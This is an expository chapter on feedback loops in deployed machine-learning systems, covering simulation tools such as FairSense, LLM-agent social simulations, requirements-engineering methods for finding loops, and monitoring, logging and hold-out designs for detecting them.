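xₜ ~ P(qₜ), dₜ = h(M(xₜ)), qₜ₊₁ ~ S(qₜ, dₜ),

where x is the input and d the decisions. The next state depends on the current one as well as on the decisions, so the simulation has the memory that a distribution map lacks.

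Here is one step of a lending run, with invented numbers:

1. The observation function draws 100 applicants from each of two groups, A and B.
2. The model predicts each applicant's probability of repaying.
3. The decision rule approves 60 applicants from each group, so the gap between their approval rates is zero.
4. The shift function adds 12 points for each repaid loan and subtracts 32 for each default. In group A, 54 borrowers repay and 6 default, which raises the applicants' average score by 4.6 points. In group B, 42 repay and 18 default, and the average falls by 0.7.
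5. FairSense saves the inputs, decisions and state, and the next step starts from the new scores.

If the thresholds stay the same, group B's approval rate will tend to fall behind. The shift function can also change the scores of refused applicants.

### Measuring unfairness over time

The saved record of a whole run is a trace. Let F(sᵢ) be the unfairness at step i of a trace with k steps, measured for example by the gap in approval rates. FairSense has two main long-term measures:

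- average increase = (1/k) Σ F(sᵢ) − F(s₁)
- maximum increase = max F(sᵢ) − F(s₁)

If the gap is 2, 5, 9, 6 and 3 percentage points over five steps, the average increase from the first step's value is 3 points and the maximum increase is 7. A developer who cares about the general trend can use the average, while one who wants to avoid any severe episode can use the maximum.

Both measures subtract the unfairness at the first step, so a lender with a constant gap of 20 points scores zero, while one whose gap rises from 0 to 3 scores worse. Because the measures show how much unfairness grows, a developer also needs to check the initial level.

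The maximum increase also reflects chance fluctuations. *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (2025) shows that randomness alone can create a temporary gap between two equal groups. A positive maximum increase is therefore not enough to show that a reinforcing loop exists.

Because the shift function is random, the same settings produce a different trace each time. FairSense handles this with Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a random process many times to estimate its typical result. It stops after m traces, when

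1.96 × (standard deviation) / (mean × √m) < 0.05.

This means the 95% margin of error is below 5% of the mean. If the standard deviation is 20% of the mean, reaching this margin takes 62 traces. The lending study needed an average of about nine traces per configuration.

### Ranking the influences

A configuration is one choice of value for every parameter. System parameters, such as the lending policy, are under the developer's control, while environmental parameters, such as the points lost after a default, are not. After simulating the configurations, FairSense fits a regression that predicts the long-term measure y from the parameters pᵢ:

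y = Σ βᵢpᵢ + Σ βᵢⱼpᵢpⱼ + ε.

The second sum runs over pairs of parameters and captures cases where the effect of one depends on the other. An analysis of variance then gives each term's η², the share of the variation in y that it explains. She and colleagues ignore terms with an η² below 1% and count 14% or more as a large effect. This procedure is a sensitivity analysis, because it measures how much each parameter affects the result.

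The share of variance each factor explains depends on the range of values the developer chooses to test. Suppose one factor changes the result by 3 points over its tested range and another changes it by 1. Variance scales with the square of the change, so the first factor explains 90% of the variance and the second 10%. If the developer narrows the first factor's range until it also changes the result by 1 point, each explains half, even though neither factor's underlying effect has changed.

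The number of configurations grows quickly, so FairSense can simulate a sample of them. It chooses the sample using a covering array, a software-testing method that includes every combination of values for any two parameters (or any three) at least once. Ten yes-or-no parameters have 1,024 configurations, but 12 are enough to cover every pair. The table shows how well the sampled rankings matched the full ones. Agreement is the share of pairs of terms that are in the same order in both rankings, calculated from the rank correlation in the paper.

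| Study | All configurations | Sample covering all pairs | Agreement | Sample covering all triples | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | 768 (2.3 hours) | 33 (6 minutes) | 89% | 135 (24 minutes) | 94% |
| Opioid scoring | 168 (3.9 hours) | 28 (39 minutes) | 81% | 85 (2 hours) | 86% |
| Policing | 105 (119 hours) | 35 (40 hours) | 100% | 105 (no saving) | – |

### The lending study

The lending study used the same credit data as Liu and colleagues. It compared a profit-maximising lender with an equal-opportunity one and varied four other parameters: the cost of a default to the bank, the points gained by repaying, the points lost by defaulting, and the form of the random shift. The 768 configurations produced 6,844 traces. On average, unfairness rose by 3.2% between the first and last steps, and it rose by at least 10% in about 17% of configurations.

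The choice of lender explained about 76% of the variation in the maximum increase in the approval gap, with smaller increases under the profit-maximising lender. The cost of a default to the bank explained about 9%, and its interaction with the choice of lender another 9%. Under the equal-opportunity lender, the gap increased more when defaults cost the bank less. This effect almost disappeared under the profit-maximising lender.

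A developer could conclude that the choice of lending rule deserves the most attention, but not that the profit-maximising lender is fairer, because the measure subtracts the initial approval gap, which may be wider for that lender.

She and colleagues also looked for Pareto-optimal configurations, in which improving one measure would make another worse. One configuration kept profit high and the maximum increase in the approval gap low. But keeping the gap in credit scores from growing conflicted with profit, so whether fairness reduces profit depends on which gap the bank wants to limit.

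### The opioid study

Many US states use software called NarxCare to score patients' risk of misusing opioids. Doctors who see a high score may prescribe less. A patient in pain may then visit more doctors, which can raise the score further. Researchers simulated this loop using hospital records and a risk model from earlier research, not NarxCare itself.

Across 168 configurations and 1,780 traces, the gap between men's and women's average risk scores rose from 0.253% to 2.859%. The type of model explained about 97% of the variation in the maximum increase. XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, produced larger increases than a small neural network. Changing the score at which doctors changed their prescriptions, across seven values from 0.3 to 0.7, had almost no effect.

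In this simulation, studying the model would help the developers more than debating the threshold. The regression doesn't explain why XGBoost did worse, and comparing two models on one dataset provides little evidence about these methods in general. There was no significant conflict between accuracy and fairness, so the developers could choose a configuration that did nearly as well as possible on any two of the measures.

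### The policing study

The third study adapted Akpinar and colleagues' simulation of predictive policing and added a feedback loop. Police discovered a larger share of the crime near the model's 50 daily hot spots than elsewhere, and these discoveries became training data. The study measured unfairness as the average difference between districts in how heavily the model over-policed them. Unfairness rose from 0.739% to 21.522% on average, over 105 configurations and 2,304 traces.

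The discovery rate outside hot spots, which ranged from 20% to 50%, explained about 69% of the variation, and unfairness grew less when this rate was higher. The rate in hot spots, which ranged from 80% to 100%, explained about 5%. Part of this difference arises because the rate outside hot spots varied over a wider range. By the paper's regression coefficients, a change of ten percentage points outside hot spots has about 2.7 times the effect of the same change inside them, so the rate outside still has the larger effect, but the gap is smaller than the one between 69% and 5%. The regression fitted less well than in the other studies, leaving about a quarter of the variation unexplained.

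She and colleagues suggest sending some patrols outside the predicted hot spots. In the trade-off analysis, configurations in which unfairness grew less also had fewer discovered crimes. But the study varied only three environmental parameters and kept the model and the number of hot spots the same. The trade-off is therefore between different circumstances, not between designs that a police department could choose.

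### The invented environment

The main objection to all three studies is that their results depend on an environment the researchers invented. If real borrowers respond differently from the simulated ones, the 76% figure applies only to the simulation.

She and colleagues reply that FairSense is meant to identify the most influential factors, which doesn't require an exact forecast. If developers don't know the size of an effect, they can test a range of values. In the lending study, for example, it made almost no difference whether a repaid loan added 8 points or 20, so a bank that accepted the rest of the simulation wouldn't need to measure that effect precisely.

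Varying the parameters works well when the uncertainty is about a number, but it can't reveal an effect that the simulation leaves out. For example, FairSense's lending study had no link from approvals to the number of people who apply. Eutopia, the simulator by Palit and colleagues, adds one. Each approval temporarily encourages more applications from the same group, and wealthier groups apply more.

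In Eutopia, the wealth gap between men and women ended at 1,181, in the simulation's units, under the profit-maximising lender. It ended at 1,087 under a lender penalised for departing from equal opportunity, which is not clearly different. Two other versions of the equal-opportunity lender produced smaller average gaps, but their results varied widely between runs. Men started out wealthier and, under the penalised equal-opportunity lender, eventually filed four times as many applications as women. A lender penalised for the wealth gap itself reduced it to 47 and kept about two-thirds of the maximum profit.

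The advantage that profit maximisation had in FairSense therefore doesn't carry over to Eutopia. The new link from approvals to applications may not be the only reason, since the two simulations also use different data, learning methods and measures of fairness. In addition, a default in Eutopia leaves the borrower's wealth unchanged, so lending too much cannot directly harm anyone. A better test would run the same simulator with and without the link. FairSense could do this if the developer made the link a parameter.

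Other work supports the concern about structure. In *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?*, Zhang, Tu and colleagues studied how decisions change people's later qualifications. According to VentureBeat's *Researchers investigate whether fairness constraints mitigate bias in algorithms*, they found that fairness rules help when acceptance mainly gives people a "leg-up", but not when it mainly makes them less motivated. The same rule can therefore have opposite effects in two environments. *Long-term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics* describes another response, in which applicants who feel unfairly treated stop applying.

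The FairSense paper also defends its results by comparing them with earlier analyses. Its policing results agree with the urn model, in which a lack of observations outside hot spots drives the bias. For lending, it cites Liu and colleagues' finding that equal opportunity can cause long-term harm. Liu and colleagues show this in theory, but in their simulations with the same credit data, demographic parity caused harm and equal opportunity did not. The lending results more closely match those of D'Amour and colleagues, whose lending agents FairSense reuses. Agreement between simulations that share assumptions is some evidence that the code works, but little evidence about real borrowers.

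### Checking a simulation against deployment data

No data exist from running a real system under every configuration, and She and colleagues consider collecting such data extremely difficult and ethically questionable. They suggest comparing the simulated environment with new observations after deployment and correcting the simulation where the two differ.

A bank could check its simulation one link at a time. It would give the shift function the decisions it made last quarter, simulate the score changes many times, and compare them with the changes in its customers' credit files. If the simulation assumes that a default lowers a score by 16 to 40 points, but the average drop in the files is 70, the bank should widen the range and repeat the sensitivity analysis. If refused applicants lose 6 points on average but the simulation assumes no change, it may be missing a link.

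Checking the links separately is important because a simulation can get the total right when errors in different links cancel out. For example, a simulation that overstates the harm from defaults and leaves out the harm from refusals may predict the total correctly under the current lending rule but not under a stricter one. A recession could also lower everyone's scores, so the bank would need a comparison group to find out how much of the fall its refusals caused.

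A stronger test is to predict the effect of a planned change before making it. If the bank is about to lower its threshold in some randomly chosen branches, it can record the simulated effect on repayments and later applications, then compare it with the actual effect. A close match would support using the simulation for similar changes, but not for a very different policy or for effects that take years to appear.

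### Simulated people

The simulations above use formulas to model people's responses. Researchers have also begun to use language-model agents, each prompted to act as a particular person. Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, created 13,835 agents and showed each a feed of 40 real posts at each of 20 steps. The agents could like, comment on or repost the posts, or follow their authors. The researchers tested several ways to increase engagement with reliable news.

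The researchers compared the simulated effect of adding news posts to a feed with the results of a field experiment on YouTube users. In the experiment, each extra percentage point of news in the recommendations raised news' share of viewing by 1.36 points. In the simulation, each extra point of news in the feed raised news' share of engagement by 1.33 points when the researchers added two posts, and by 1.11 when they added four. The results are close, although the studies measured different behaviour on different platforms.

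Moving news to the top of the feed had a much larger simulated effect, but no comparable human study exists. About 70% of the engagement in the unmodified feeds went to the first three posts. People also favour the top of a feed, but a language model reads the whole feed as one text and may favour its beginning for other reasons. Li and colleagues therefore advise caution about the size of the simulated effect. Their simulation has no feedback loop, because the agents' reactions don't change what the feed shows them later.

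*Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (2026) includes a loop in which agents write short posts and vote on one another's, and the ranked results influence what they write next. In 448 trials with seven model variants, the feed made the agents' wording more alike. The paper presents this as a finding about language-model agents, not people. As *APS* (2026) notes, agents that act plausibly in small scenes may still produce unrealistic results for a whole population over time.

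Comparisons between simulated designs can also mislead, because a design may change what kind of person the model simulates. *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent prompted to be a 30-year-old man. If a health coach talks to him in technical terms, the language model may start to act like a serious athlete, while a more general conversation may lead it to act like a less active man. If satisfaction is then higher with one coach, the reason could be that the coach is better or that the simulated man is different. The paper calls this unintended change user drift. It could accumulate in a simulated feedback loop, because each step would start with people whom the previous step had changed by mistake.

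To detect drift, Lin and colleagues ask the agents about traits that the treatment shouldn't affect, such as race or citizenship. If the answers differ between treatments, the simulated people differ too. They found these differences in several families of models. To counter this, they add details to each agent's description and keep them the same under every treatment. In the survey experiment, details closely related to the question reduced the drift, while general ones such as region and income sometimes increased it at first. Li and colleagues described their agents only by name, age, gender and education, so their comparisons would benefit from the same check.

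## Finding loops during requirements work

A simulation tests only the links its developers put into it, so someone has to find those links first. A team can start looking for them during requirements engineering, before it builds anything. This is the part of a software project where people work out what a system should achieve and what must be true of the world for it to succeed.

### The world and the machine

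Jackson (1995) distinguished the machine, meaning the computer and its software, from the world. The machine receives information about the world only through sensors and the data people enter, and it affects the world only when a device or a person acts on its output. Christian Kästner's textbook chapter *Gathering Requirements* applies this distinction to a smartwatch for elderly people, which detects falls from its motion sensors and calls for help through the wearer's phone.

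| Term | What it covers | In the watch |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement (REQ) | What should happen in the world | A wearer who falls gets help |
| Specification (SPEC) | What the software should output for each input | If the model reports a fall and nobody presses "I'm fine", the watch calls after 30 seconds |
| Environmental assumptions (ASM) | How the world relates to the inputs and outputs | People wear the watch, its sensors capture its movement, and responders come when it calls |
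| Implementation (IMPL) | What the software actually does | The running code and the trained model |

The developers want to be able to show that

ASM ∧ SPEC ⊨ REQ and IMPL ⊨ SPEC,

where ∧ means "and" and ⊨ means "guarantees". If the assumptions are true and the software meets its specification, the system fulfils its requirement.

Software can meet its specification and still fail because an assumption behind the specification is false. In 1993, Lufthansa Flight 2904 overran a runway in Warsaw. The requirement was that the thrust reversers, which slow a plane after landing, must never engage in the air. Software cannot directly observe whether a plane is in the air, so the developers assumed that it was on the ground if each landing gear carried at least 6.3 tons or the wheels were turning faster than 72 knots. On the wet, windy runway, neither condition was met for several seconds, and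 the software blocked the reversers as specified.

In Warsaw, the weather made the assumption false. In a feedback loop, the software's own output helps to do so.

### How a loop breaks the guarantee

Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, use a zoo turnstile to show how engineers get from a requirement to a specification. The requirement is that entries never exceed payments. The software can't detect entries or make anyone pay, but it can detect coins and pushes on the barrier, and it can lock the barrier. The engineers know that each visitor has to push the barrier before entering and that nobody can push it while it is locked. The software can therefore fulfil the requirement by keeping the barrier locked whenever the number of pushes equals the number of payments.

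Jackson and Zave allow this reasoning to use only facts that hold whatever the machine does. A course page, the University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, defines such a fact as one that describes the environment as it would be "without or in spite of the machine". The mechanics of a turnstile pass this test, but many assumptions behind learned models do not. The watch shows how the guarantee then fails:

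1. At launch, people wear the watch everywhere, including in the garden. ASM is true, and together with SPEC it guarantees REQ.
2. The software runs as specified. No model is perfect, so the specification allows some false alarms, and gardening sets off several.
3. The false alarms annoy people, and some of them take the watch off before gardening. ASM is now false.
4. IMPL still meets SPEC, so tests of the software find nothing wrong. But someone who falls in the garden may get no help, and REQ fails.

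The formula is still valid, because its conclusion only has to be true when the assumptions hold. The failure is a side effect at this point, and it becomes a feedback loop when the missing hours of gardening change the data for the next model.

A team can often repair the reasoning by describing how the world responds to the software instead of what state the world is in. Whether people wear the watch in the garden depends on how the watch behaves, so the team could instead write "People who get more than one false alarm a month in the garden tend to stop wearing it there", which, if true, would hold however the watch behaves. The team could then derive a specification from that statement, such as a limit on false alarms during gardening. The distribution map serves the same purpose in the theory of retraining, since it describes the data each possible model would produce.

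Software engineers noticed the underlying problem long before they used learned models. Meir Lehman, who studied how large programs change over the years, wrote in 1980 that a program of this kind "has become a part of the world it models" (quoted in *Programs, life cycles, and laws of software evolution*, 2020). His *Laws of Software Evolution Revisited* adds that installing and running software changes the setting it was designed for. This is partly why assumptions that were justified at the start go out of date.

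### The watch and the shop

*Gathering Requirements* follows the watch's feedback loop through retraining. With less data from gardening, the next model is worse at distinguishing gardening from falling, so it raises more false alarms and more people discard their watches.

An example with invented numbers shows why the company might not notice. Suppose its customers garden for 5,000 hours a week, and ten of them fall while gardening. At first everyone wears the watch, which raises one false alarm every 50 hours and detects 90% of falls. That makes 100 false alarms a week, and nine people get help. Later, people leave the watch indoors for 60% of their gardening, and the retrained model raises a false alarm every 40 hours. The company now counts only 50 false alarms a week, and the watch still detects 90% of the falls that happen while someone is wearing it, but on average only 3.6 of the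 ten people get help.

The "I'm fine" button creates another loop. A person who has fallen may press it out of embarrassment. If the company treats that answer as proof of a false alarm, it trains the next model to ignore a real fall. The chapter suggests separate buttons for "I did not fall" and "I do not need help right now". The chapter also describes an outside shift, in which a company collects its data in senior homes and then sells to people with plush carpets, which change the sensor readings from a fall. The watch didn't cause that difference, so better data alone would solve the problem.

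The chapter's other example is an online shop that wants to rank the products that most customers like highest. The shop assumes that past purchases and reviews show what people like, but its own ranking influences what they buy. Suppose 800 visitors look only at the top product and 5% of them buy it, while 200 look only at the product below it and 8% of them buy that one. The shop sells 40 of the first and 16 of the second, so a ranking by sales keeps the first on top even though visitors who look at the second are more likely to buy it.

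The shop could use a more complex specification and rank products by sales per view, which would put the lower product first. This adds the assumption that a high position affects whether people look at a product but not how much they trust it. The shop could also settle for a weaker requirement that it can measure. Accepting reviews only from real customers, which the chapter suggests as a defence against fake reviews, would not break this loop because the ranking influences who buys each product.

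### A procedure, applied to lending

Kang and Meira-Góes propose that requirements work should include understanding who could suffer harm, modelling the loop, and planning how to monitor it and intervene. Jackson's framework adds a written record of assumptions. Lehman and Ramil (2001), in *Rules and Tools for Software Evolution Planning and Management*, explain that individual developers build assumptions into a program without documenting them, and that teams which record and review their assumptions are less likely to meet unexpected behaviour as the world changes. Together, these ideas give a four-step procedure, which a bank could apply to its lending model as follows.

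1. **Identify the affected people and the possible harms.** The list should include applicants and borrowers, but also people who have given up applying and other lenders who rely on the same credit files. Kang and Meira-Góes warn that even the people affected may not foresee the harm, so the bank needs experts as well as interviews. A debt adviser, for instance, would know what people do after a refusal.
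2. **Trace the outputs back to the inputs.** For each output, the team asks who acts on it, what changes as a result, and whether the change can reach an input or a training record. The team can also work backwards. The credit score falls when other lenders check the file, they check it when someone applies to them, and people apply to them after this bank refuses a loan. A causal loop diagram records these links, and a simulation can then explore how strong they might be.
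3. **Record the assumptions.** The team marks every assumption that the bank's own decisions could make false.
4. **Decide what to monitor.** Each marked assumption needs a measurement, a value that triggers a review, and a person who has the authority to respond.

The table shows what the bank might write down.

| Assumption | How lending decisions could make it false | Requirement | What to monitor |
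|---|---|---|---|
| A lower credit score means a higher risk | Refused applicants try other lenders, whose checks lower the score | A refusal shall not by itself make a later refusal more likely | Change in refused applicants' scores before they reapply |
| Repayment records represent all applicants | The bank sees repayment only on the loans it grants | The bank shall approve a small random share of applicants just below the threshold | Default rate in this group, compared with the model's predictions |
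| The interest rate does not affect repayment | A higher rate makes payments harder to meet | The bank shall store the rate with every outcome and test its effect before retraining | Default rates of similar borrowers who pay different rates |
| Next year's applicants will resemble this year's | Refusals discourage some people from applying | The bank shall review the model if applications from any group fall by 10% in a year | Applications from each group |

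The requirement about repeated refusals describes the world, so the developers must derive a specification from it. They could write that if a refused applicant returns within a year, the software shall use the score from the first application unless the file shows a missed payment or new debt. Under this rule, the applicant in the earlier example would still be only two points short of the threshold, rather than 17 points short after three credit checks. The rule assumes that credit files record missed payments promptly, and the team should add that assumption to the list.

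Approving random applicants costs the bank money whenever one defaults. Managers have to accept that cost before launch, which is a practical reason to raise the problem during requirements work.

### Hazard analysis and community modelling

The procedure covers only the people and harms that the team thinks of. STPA (system-theoretic process analysis), a method from safety engineering, makes the search more systematic by starting from losses. *Planning for Mistakes* (Kästner and Vasilescu, 2025) teaches a short version. The team lists the stakeholders, including indirect ones such as people who live near the tracks of a driverless train, and what each of them values. For each value, the team names the loss, writes a requirement that would prevent it, and looks for reasons the system might violate the requirement.

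For the watch, this method would include ambulance crews. They value their time, the loss is a wasted trip, and the requirement is a limit on needless calls. If the watch exceeds that limit, crews may treat its calls as less urgent. Help then arrives more slowly, and people have less reason to wear the watch. A team that studied only the watch's users could miss this link.

The short version has no step for tracing an output back to an input, so the team still needs the diagram. Kästner and Vasilescu describe hazard analysis as essentially "structured brainstorming" and point out that a team can mitigate only the risks it knows about. Some teams may never consider the method. *Towards Safe ML-Based Systems in Presence of Feedback Loops* (Biswas, She and Kang, 2023) observes that people don't usually regard lending or policing software as safety-critical, although it can do serious and lasting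 harm. *Engineering a Safer Recommender System* applies a systems-safety approach to recommenders and connects well-known failures to flaws in how those systems handled users' reactions.

Another way to find missing links is to let the people affected draw the diagram. *Participatory Problem Formulation for Fairer Machine Learning Through Community Based System Dynamics* (Martin, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2020) recommends that communities learn to build causal loop diagrams and simulations themselves, instead of only answering a modeller's questions. Delays and feedback are central to these diagrams, so the method is better for finding loops than an ordinary interview.

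Their main example is an algorithm that chose patients for extra care. Its designers wanted to find people with complex health needs but predicted health spending, because they assumed that sicker people had spent more. Black patients had spent less because they had less access to care, so the algorithm underestimated their needs. Martin and colleagues think it likely that Black community members with experience of the US healthcare system would have prevented this mistake. That is plausible, but nobody tested it, and the assumption was false before anyone used the algorithm, so the case doesn't show that the method finds feedback loops. The evidence for the method comes from public health, ecology and social work, and the paper reports no trial in machine learning. We also can't expect a community to know how a company builds its training data, so engineers have to supply that part of the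 diagram.

### The strength-and-impact matrix

Once a team has listed possible loops, it has to decide which need the most attention. Fybish and Susnjak offer a matrix that rates each loop as low, medium or high on two scales, strength and impact. Strength is how much a model's deployment changes the data it later receives. Impact is how serious the consequences of that change are. A hurricane forecast may save many lives, but its impact in this sense is negligible because the forecast doesn't affect the hurricane.

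The matrix has three zones:

- If strength is low and impact is low or medium, the team only needs to monitor for outside shifts.
- If strength is medium or high but impact is low, as with music recommendations, the team can rely on automatic retraining.
- If impact is high, as with bail decisions and credit scores, people should redesign the system around its purpose and avoid automatic retraining.

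The written definitions of the zones don't cover medium impact combined with medium or high strength. Online shop recommendations and surge pricing for taxi rides are both left out as a result, although the paper suggests a separate strategy for each.

It is easy to misclassify a system, as one of the paper's own examples shows. Fybish and Susnjak give a shop's demand forecast a low rating for strength and conclude that automatic retraining is safe. But suppose the forecast is 80 loaves and 100 customers want one. The shop stocks and sells 80, so a model retrained on sales will predict 80 again. The example's medium rating for impact is also based on the cost of inaccurate forecasts in general, which the definition excludes.

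Fybish and Susnjak acknowledge that placing a system in the matrix is subjective, and they leave practical tools for doing so to future work. They report no trial in which teams used the matrix. It can help a team discuss priorities among loops the team has already found, but it doesn't help find new ones. The strength of a loop is also often unknown before deployment.

### Causal models in specifications

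*Causal Models in Requirement Specifications for Machine Learning* (Heyn, Mao and colleagues, 2025) proposes making a causal graph part of the specification. Engineers draw the causes and effects they know about, then use a standard rule, d-separation, to work out which variables the model needs and which should be statistically independent of each other.

Two Siemens engineers and two researchers tried this in three workshops in 2022 on a prototype that detects cooling faults in electric motors. A broken fan blade can cause both vibration and a cooling fault, but vibration can also occur when cooling is normal. So the group required the training data to include mechanical faults without cooling faults, and ruled out any diagnosis based on vibration alone. The graph also implied that vibration should be independent of the surrounding temperature. If the two become correlated during operation,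 an assumption has probably failed, and a monitor can raise an alarm.

This could be a useful way to turn assumptions into checks, but the only evidence is one demonstration by people developing the method, with no comparison group. Heyn and colleagues call it a vision for further research. The method also requires engineers to remove cycles from the graph, so they would have to unroll a feedback loop over time to draw it. In the Siemens example, the graph ends with the model's diagnosis and leaves out what technicians do next. If they repair every motor that sets off an alarm, later data will contain few advanced faults, and engineers could not see this from the graph.

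### Reward Reports

A specification describes a system at one time, while a loop can take years to develop. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, propose a document that developers keep updating after deployment. It applies to any system that people repeatedly retrain, and distinguishes three kinds of feedback:

- **Control feedback** runs from what the system observes to what it does, under fixed rules. The watch senses a sudden movement and raises an alarm.
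- **Behavioural feedback** runs from data to the rules themselves. The company retrains the watch's model on users' answers.
- **Exogenous feedback** occurs when the setting changes in response to the system. People stop wearing the watch in the garden.

The term "exogenous" can cause confusion because Fybish and Susnjak use it for shifts that the model did not cause, while exogenous feedback in a Reward Report is a reaction to the system.

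The report's six sections cover basic details, the goal of the optimisation, the institutions and people involved, implementation, evaluation, and maintenance. Several of its questions are directly about feedback loops. Developers have to state which reactions of the environment they included in the optimisation and which they left out. They also name events that will trigger a review, such as a measurement crossing a safety threshold or a demand from a specified group of stakeholders. A changelog records each update and the reason for it, so later teams can see which assumptions earlier teams dropped.

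Gilbert and colleagues completed Reward Reports for four systems, including Meta's BlenderBot 3 chatbot and the film recommender MovieLens. Writing the chatbot's report raised questions such as how often Meta would retrain the model and which outputs would make it take the chatbot offline. These examples show that people can fill in the template for very different systems, but not that teams with a Reward Report find more loops or cause less harm than teams without one.

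### Whether teams look for loops

No published study appears to measure how often development teams look for feedback loops, so the available evidence is indirect. *Gathering Requirements* observes that engineers concentrate on implementation mistakes, for which they have plenty of testing tools, although false assumptions seem to be the more pressing problem in discussions of safety, fairness and feedback loops. This observation is based on experience, not a survey. Kang and Meira-Góes wrote in 2022 that software engineers had studied loops relatively little, and that most testing tools assume a single snapshot of the environment.

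Research on related questions supports this. Heyn and colleagues cite surveys in which specifying a model's training data remains an unsolved problem, and a team that doesn't specify its data is unlikely to record how the model might change that data. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) cites work by Ahmad and colleagues, who found that industry guidelines on responsible AI include advice to identify errors and link them to users' needs, but that requirements engineering for AI has not yet adopted it.

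### Loops that nobody foresees

Many loops depend on how people and institutions adapt over the years, which may be impossible to predict. Kang and Meira-Góes concede that nobody could reasonably expect the creators of early social media to have foreseen all its side effects. Lehman claims more generally that the results of using software in the real world are inherently uncertain, and that developers can't know exactly where the uncertainty lies. A long list of assumptions could therefore give a team false confidence that it has found everything.

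A list of possible feedback loops is worth making even though it may be incomplete. Researchers have described loops in lending, policing, medicine and online ranking, so a team building another such system can start from known cases. Kästner and Vasilescu advise reading about failures in competing projects, and they list "Nobody could have foreseen this" among the common excuses for software mistakes.

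Kang and Meira-Góes recommend assuming that some of the remaining loops will appear, and preparing to detect and respond to unexplained changes. Dietterich (2025) likewise treats safety as continual redesign in *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?*

Even this plan depends on early decisions about what to measure. If the watch company tracks how many hours people wear the watch, it can notice that they are taking it off even if nobody predicted this. The watch will appear to have improved if the company tracks only false alarms. The company also has to start recording before the first false alarms change people's habits, because it can't reconstruct the original habits later.

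## Detecting and limiting loops in a running system

If the watch company notices that people are wearing the watch for fewer hours, it has to find out why before it retrains the model. False alarms may have annoyed them, or a cold spring may have kept them indoors. Retraining on recent data usually helps after an outside shift, but it can strengthen the loop if the model caused the shift.

### Why a drift alarm is not enough

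Monitoring software typically compares recent data with older data and raises an alarm if the two differ too much. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) tested two popular detectors on simulated data with a reinforcing loop. ADWIN, which looks for changes in the incoming data, detected all but the weakest loops when the deployed model was driving them, but a recession could have set off the same alarm. DDM, which looks for a rise in the model's error rate, detected none of the loops because they didn't make the model less accurate.

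A model can also keep shaping its data without setting off any alarm. In the simulations, the mix of cases stopped changing once the model had driven it to a stable state. A bank whose refusals had already discouraged a group from applying would likewise see a steady but low number of applications from that group.

To attribute a change to the model, a team needs to compare cases the model affected with similar cases it did not. Suppose readmissions fall from 20% to 17% in hospitals that use a model and from 20% to 18.5% in hospitals that don't. If both groups would have changed by the same amount without the model, the model accounts for 1.5 percentage points of the three-point drop and outside causes account for the rest. Choosing at random which hospitals use the model makes that assumption much safer.

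### What to log

*Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes a Microsoft system that records the context, action and outcome of every decision, along with the probability with which the system chose that action. A team that wants to trace a feedback loop needs to record a little more than this.

| What to record | What goes wrong without it |
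|---|---|
| Model version and time | Nobody can match a change in the data to a release |
| Inputs as they stood at the time | A credit score looked up later may already reflect the refusal |
| Prediction and recommended decision | Nobody can tell which cases the model could have influenced |
| Final decision, and whether it followed the recommendation | A person's choice looks like the model's |
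| Probability of the action | Analysts can't correct for how the system selected cases |
| Outcome, and when it became known | Outcomes that arrive quickly dominate the newest data |

Editors at the news site MSN sometimes locked a story in place, overriding the system's choice. Agarwal and colleagues say that typical systems record only the editors' choice. An analyst would then credit the story's clicks to the algorithm and use a probability that belonged to a different story.

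Delays can also distort the data. Clickbait gets clicks quickly, so at first it looks better than it is. In lending, an early default is visible within months, but full repayment may take years, so a new batch of loans looks worse than it is. The Microsoft system holds back every record for the same length of time before training on it.

*Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) points out that when software chooses actions at random, the probability of each action is known by construction. Someone has to estimate these probabilities afterwards if a doctor makes the decision instead.

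### Staged rollouts and hold-out groups

In a staged rollout, an organisation releases the model to a few sites at a time. If it chooses the order at random, the sites still waiting serve as a comparison group. This adds little work, because few organisations can launch everywhere at once. But the comparison ends when the last site gets the model, which may be too early to detect a loop that works through credit files or people's habits.

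To continue the comparison, a hospital can keep a hold-out group, a random set of patients who get no risk score and whom doctors treat according to usual practice. The hospital trains the next model only on these patients, because the current model has not affected their outcomes. Liley and colleagues briefly suggested this for medical risk scores, and Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022) worked out the details in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*. Patients who received a score but no treatment are not a substitute, because doctors had reasons for leaving them untreated.

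The group has to be large enough to train a good model, but everyone in it goes without the score. If N is the total number of patients and n the number in the hold-out group, the total cost is

k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n),

where k₁ is the average cost for a patient without a score and k₂(n) is the average cost for a patient whose score comes from a model trained on n people. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues applied this to a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. For 400,000 pregnancies over five years, they estimated that the best hold-out group would have 10,271 women, or 2.6%. A more flexible method gave 13,313, with almost the same expected number of cases (8,164 instead of 8,172). They recommend erring on the large side, because a group that is too small makes the next model worse for everyone else. The exact figures are only illustrative, since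 they come from synthetic data and assume that doctors give aspirin to the 10% of women with the highest predicted risk.

### How many cases a comparison needs

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether its model lowers readmissions from 10% to 8%. It wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size (80% power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. With equal groups, the number of patients needed in each is

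(1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.10 × 0.90 + 0.08 × 0.92] / (0.10 − 0.08)² ≈ 3,200.

*Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) gives a simpler formula, which yields about 1,570. At that size, the expected test result just reaches the threshold for significance, so the hospital would miss the effect about half the time.

Detecting a smaller effect, such as a fall from 10% to 9%, takes far more patients, about 13,500 per group. A small hold-out group also makes the comparison take longer. At a hospital that discharges 10,000 patients a year, detecting a fall from 10% to 8% would take less than eight months with equal groups. With only 5% of patients in the hold-out group, it would take almost four years, because the comparison would need about 1,840 hold-out patients and 35,000 others.

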